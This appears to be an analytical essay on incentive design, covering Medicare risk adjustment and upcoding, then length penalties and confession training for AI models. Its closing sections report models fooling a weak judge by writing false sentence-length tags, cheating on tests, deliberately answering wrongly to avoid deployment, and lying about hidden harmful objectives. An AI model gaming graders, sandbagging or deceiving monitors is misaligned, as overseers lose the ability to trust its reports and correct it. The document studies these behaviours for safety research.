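In 2004, Medicare began phasing in risk scores based on diagnoses. The new formula explained about 11% of the variation in costs, and plans had less reason to avoid people with a recorded illness. Brown and colleagues tested the effect with a national survey linked to Medicare claims from 1994 to 2006. They used the new formula to calculate the scores people would have had before 2004, then compared people who joined a private plan with those who stayed in traditional Medicare.

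Before 2004, the joiners' scores were 0.305 lower, on a scale where the average is about 1. Afterwards, the gap shrank by about a third. In *Service-Level Selection*, Park, Basu and colleagues also found that the new formula made plans less likely to avoid high-cost people.

But the joiners did not become more expensive. Before 2004, they had cost Medicare $2,847 a year less than the stayers, and this difference hardly changed afterward. Plans now attracted people who had more diagnoses but whose care cost over $1,200 a year less than their scores predicted. If the same sort of people had kept joining, the new formula would have predicted their costs about correctly.

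Brown and colleagues explain this with an example in which three groups each make up a third of the population.

| Group | Cost of care | Single payment | Payment by diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Cancer in remission | 6 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Cancer treated with chemotherapy | 13 | 8 | 9.5 |

With a single payment, a plan does best by attracting people without a diagnosis, and Medicare overpays by 3 for each of them. When Medicare pays by diagnosis, the plan does best by attracting cancer patients in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5. Whether paying by diagnosis increases the overpayment depends on how much costs vary among cancer patients. If the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment falls to 2.5.

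Real payment categories contained similar opportunities. One combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although women in it cost about $1,200 a year less than men. After 2004, women in that category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not.

Brown and colleagues found no evidence that the change reduced overpayments overall. Using death rates as a stand-in for costs, they estimated that selection added $317 a year per member. This estimate is rough, and their main comparison of joiners and stayers relied on only about 1,500 people who switched. They describe the evidence from later years as mixed, since one study found less selection in 2007 and 2008 and another found about the same amount.

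The history shows the problems a single payment can cause, but it also weakens the case for category-based payment. Categories reduced selection between people with and without diagnoses, but they created a new reason to select among people with the same diagnosis. They also made upcoding profitable, which it had not been under demographic payment.

### Accuracy against incentives

Geruso and McGuire (2014), in *Tradeoffs in the Design of Health Plan Payment Systems*, measure what a payer gives up by making payments more accurate. They call accuracy "fit":

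fit = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between cost and payment) ÷ (sum of squared gaps between cost and average cost).

The incentive to control costs, called "power", is the share of an extra dollar of care that the insurer pays. Paying one flat sum for everyone gives a fit of 0 and a power of 1, while reimbursing every dollar gives a fit of 1 and a power of 0. If the payer gives a weight of r to the average cost and 1 − r to the person's actual cost, power is r and fit is 1 − r². When r is 0.8, the insurer keeps 80% of the incentive to save, and fit rises from 0 to 0.36.

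Payment by diagnosis may not avoid this trade-off, even though it pays for illness rather than treatment. A diagnosis enters the record only when a patient receives care, so an insurer that prevents a visit may also lose a payment. To measure this effect, Geruso and McGuire randomly deleted a tenth of the medical events from insurance claims for about two million people, then recalculated the payments under the rules of the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces.

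| What adjusts the payment | Fit | Power, hospital care |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses from the same year | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Diagnoses from the previous year | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Very high actual costs (reinsurance) | over 0.5 | 0.72 |

The figure of 0.62 means that when an insurer avoids a dollar of hospital care, it loses 38 cents in payments. The second row assumes that everyone stays with the same insurer for both years.

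Under reinsurance, the insurer got back 80% of a person's costs between $60,000 and $250,000. The scheme ignored diagnoses, yet it helped with the most expensive patients and did better than same-year diagnoses on both measures. An insurer can collect more reinsurance only by spending more on care, not by relabelling a patient, and it bears a fifth of the extra cost itself.

Reinsurance does less for ordinary hard cases than its high fit suggests. The measure of fit squares the errors, so a few extremely expensive patients dominate it. Someone with a predictable $20,000 of costs every year never reaches the reinsurance threshold, and an insurer would still prefer to avoid that person. The simulation measured the incentives in the payment rules, not how insurers responded to them, and it removed real care instead of adding false diagnoses.

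A payment formula that uses only traits the insurer can't influence, such as age, keeps a power of 1, according to *A framework for ex-ante evaluation of the potential effects of risk equalization* (2024). The article adds that using diagnoses may still be better overall, because reducing selection has benefits that the power measure leaves out.

### A flat cut that leaves each code profitable

Medicare's 5.9% cut to private plans' risk scores only partly ignores labels. It takes the same percentage from every member's score, but the score still depends on the member's diagnoses. In KFF's example, Mr. Smith's obesity diagnosis is worth $164 a month to the plan with the cut and would be worth about $174 without it. Any percentage cut below 100% would leave a false diagnosis profitable unless an audit found it.

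The cut also underpays honest plans. A plan that records diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does receives 5.9% too little, while one that codes 20% more heavily still receives about 13% too much. A plan has to code 6.3% more than traditional Medicare to offset the cut. Congress has required an adjustment since 2010, when it was 3.41%. The minimum rose to about 4.9% in 2014 and 5.9% in 2018, according to a letter to Medicare from MedPAC (2026).

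Plans kept adding diagnoses after the last increase in the cut. MedPAC estimates that, after the cut, the remaining excess grew from 3% in 2018 to 10% in 2022. Georgetown CHIR attributes the growth to plans' use of technology and better coding practices. Eight of the ten largest insurers coded at least 5 percentage points above the cut in 2024, according to MedPAC.

A cut that followed the industry's average coding could recover the total overpayment, but it would hardly change an individual insurer's incentive. An insurer with a tenth of the members would bear only about a tenth of the extra cut its own codes caused and would keep the rest of the gain. CMS is leaving the cut at 5.9% for 2027, according to Becker's (*CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*).

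### Fewer and flatter categories in V28

V28, the payment formula that Medicare phased in between 2024 and 2026, ignores some labels completely. CMS removed some conditions from the formula that left plans a lot of discretion over coding, and it kept some related categories but gave them the same weight.

Diabetes is an example of equal weights. For a typical older member, the previous formula, V24, gave diabetes a weight of 0.302 with complications and 0.105 without. V28 gives both 0.166. A plan therefore gains nothing by exaggerating a diabetic member's complications, though it still gains by reporting diabetes in someone who doesn't have it. This creates a small version of the surgeon's problem, because Medicare now pays the same for diabetics who need little care and those who need a lot.

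MedPAC compared coding intensity in 2024 under both formulas and calculated that V28 reduced the coding difference by almost nine percentage points. The reduction was largest for the insurers that had coded most heavily, which the flat cut could not achieve. An earlier revision in 2014 also removed some conditions but reduced the difference by only 2 to 2.5 points.

These figures measure the formula's effect before plans had much chance to adapt. Risk scores for 2024 use diagnoses from 2023, when V28 had not yet affected any payments. MedPAC's projection for 2026 also assumes that coding grows by 0.7 points a year, based on the trend under the old formula. MedPAC warns that coding may change as plans adjust to the new formula.

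Plans show signs of adjusting. Besides AI tools, companies now sell training programmes and coding manuals for V28, according to Georgetown CHIR. This shows demand, but not how well the products work. Plans' finances don't settle the question either. Arnold Ventures cites evidence that plans absorbed more than three quarters of the lost revenue and left members' benefits largely unchanged. They could do that without finding any new diagnoses.

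CMS will use V28 again in 2027, which gives insurers more time to adapt, so the lasting reduction will probably be no larger than the early one.

### One price for most office visits

Medicare also came close to ignoring the label on doctors' visits. In July 2018, CMS proposed a single price for visits at levels 2 to 5 in its 2019 physician fee schedule.

| Type of patient | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Proposed single price |
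|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | $45 | $74 | $109 | $148 | $93 |
| New | $76 | $110 | $167 | $211 | $135 |

A doctor who billed an established patient's level 3 visit as level 5 gained $74 under the existing prices but would have gained nothing under the proposal. CMS also wanted the proposal to reduce paperwork by no longer requiring doctors to document every visit in enough detail to justify its level.

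Medical groups, including the American Medical Association, objected that the change would penalise doctors who treat complicated patients. A doctor who saw only level 5 patients would have been paid 37% less for each established patient. Such doctors might have avoided complicated patients or asked them to come back more often, because splitting one long visit into two short ones would have brought in $186 instead of $93. CMS had proposed extra payments for primary care and some specialties, but these would have brought back some of the categories that the single price was meant to remove.

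In November 2018, CMS postponed the change to 2021 and decided to keep a separate price for level 5. A year later it dropped the single price and adopted the association's new rules for choosing a level. Since the single price never took effect, the objections remain predictions about how doctors would have behaved. But they fit the evidence on private plans, which found ways to attract cheaper members under both kinds of payment.

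### Uniform length penalties in training

A uniform length penalty deducts the same amount for extra length on every problem, regardless of the model's label or the problem's difficulty. It can discourage reasoning that a hard problem needs. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem are long and succeed 40% of the time, and the other half are short guesses that always fail. If a correct answer earns 1 point and long attempts lose 0.5 for their length, long attempts average −0.1 and short ones 0, so the model scores better by guessing. PACE, which bases the penalty on the solve rate, deducts only about 0.05 from the long attempts, so they average about 0.35.

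Feng and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model with PACE and again without its adjustment for difficulty.

| Benchmark | Penalty adjusted for difficulty | No adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 52.7%, 5,525 tokens | 42.5%, 5,396 tokens |
| AIME25 | 39.4%, 5,849 tokens | 31.6%, 6,538 tokens |
| MATH500 | 93.1%, 1,390 tokens | 80.2%, 1,414 tokens |

The model without the adjustment lost 8 to 13 percentage points of accuracy and saved almost no tokens. It lost about a fifth of its correct answers on the two AIME contests and a seventh on MATH500, which is easier. This fits the idea that a uniform penalty reduces accuracy most on hard problems, but the training run also became unstable, which may have caused part of the loss.

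In the same project, a model trained without either of PACE's two safeguards got 96% of the easiest MATH500 problems right but only 7% of the hardest. Its low score on the hardest problems can't be attributed to the uniform penalty alone, because the model lacked both the adjustment for difficulty and the opening steps that PACE supplies early in training.

Uniform penalties don't always hurt hard problems most. Efficient-R, which Feng and colleagues also evaluated, applies one to all outputs. It cut the 7-billion-parameter model's average length by 40%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points on AIME24, 5.3 on AIME25 and 4.3 on GSM8K's school word problems. Together with the conflicting results of *Apriel-Reasoner* and *The Halt Vector*, this suggests that the loss of accuracy depends on the size and form of the penalty.

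GRPO may allow a uniform penalty without much of this drawback, though this is an inference from its formula and has not been tested here. Suppose the program deducts a very small amount for length, and only from correct answers. As with ALP, dividing by the standard deviation would strongly push the model to be brief on problems it always solves, but the deduction would matter little where some attempts fail. Problems the model never solves would carry no length penalty, unlike with ALP. The pressure would therefore vary with difficulty, even though the penalty is the same for every correct answer and the model never supplies a label.

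### Confessions that don't affect the answer's score

A developer may want the agent's own account of a case even if the account doesn't affect the penalty. Joglekar and colleagues separate the account from the penalty by using confessions. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything uncertain.

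A second model scores the report for honesty. As OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains, a model that cheats on a test can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22% if the model broke them in 20% of cases, and about 9% if it broke them in half.

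One experiment deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the judge. OpenAI reports that as training went on, the judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but the model confessed more accurately and eventually admitted nearly all of them.

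In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why the same judge could work better for confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model then reports on its answer, a false denial might fool the judge half the time, but an honest admission can point to the exact line where the model cheated. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average than denying it.

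This argument depends on how persuasive the model is. If a more capable model could fool the judge with 95% of its denials, and the judge accepted only 90% of honest admissions, lying would again earn more. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little training computation, and hasn't established that the result holds at larger scale.

### Where confessions fail

Most missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but it limits how much confessions can help with labels about difficulty, because a model that sincerely mistakes a routine case for an exceptional one won't report the error.

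In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training made the model much more likely to identify its bad behaviour as a failure to follow a specific instruction. It made little difference when the model hadn't behaved badly, because even before this training the model seldom confessed to things it hadn't done.

Results on one test appeared to get worse after training. In this test, the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment, which gave it a reason to answer questions wrongly on purpose. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the missing explanation matters for self-labels. If a model failed easy problems to make them look hard, a developer would learn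 little from an admission that its answers were wrong unless the model also gave the reason.

Barak and colleagues also tested whether confessions help a second model monitor the first. A monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, though the confession sometimes helped. They note that these tests were poorly suited to confessions, because many were about what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had done something wrong. Confessions also follow a fixed structure, so they may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about.

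*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) tested a related method. The researchers trained models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked, then gave the models hidden harmful objectives and questioned them. Detection of the hidden objectives reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms. Without this training, the model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. This supports the idea that a habit of admitting small errors can carry over to more serious ones. The training method differed from OpenAI's, and the models had been told to pursue the hidden objectives, so the study doesn't replicate OpenAI's result.

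### Why an honest report can't set the penalty

Confessions protect the honesty of a model's self-report by keeping it out of the answer's score, so they don't remove the gain from mislabelling. Suppose a developer keeps the penalties of 10 points for a "routine" error and 2 for an "exceptional" one, and asks the model afterwards whether its label was true. At a 25% error rate, a false "exceptional" label still saves an average of 2 points per case. The model can keep those points and also earn the full reward for admitting that the label was false.

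If the developer uses the confession to restore the 10-point penalty, the model loses those 2 points on average by admitting the false label. The confession is then another self-label with its own mislabelling gain. The model will keep confessing honestly only if the reward for honesty is greater than what it loses by admitting the truth.

A developer could instead combine confessions with a single penalty. The answer would lose 5 points for an error under either label, and the model would report separately whether it found the case exceptional. It would have no reason to distort that report to protect its score, and the developer could use the reports to decide which kinds of case need better training data or clearer instructions. The single penalty would still be too harsh on hard cases, and reducing it for cases the model reported as exceptional would bring back the incentive to call cases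 exceptional.
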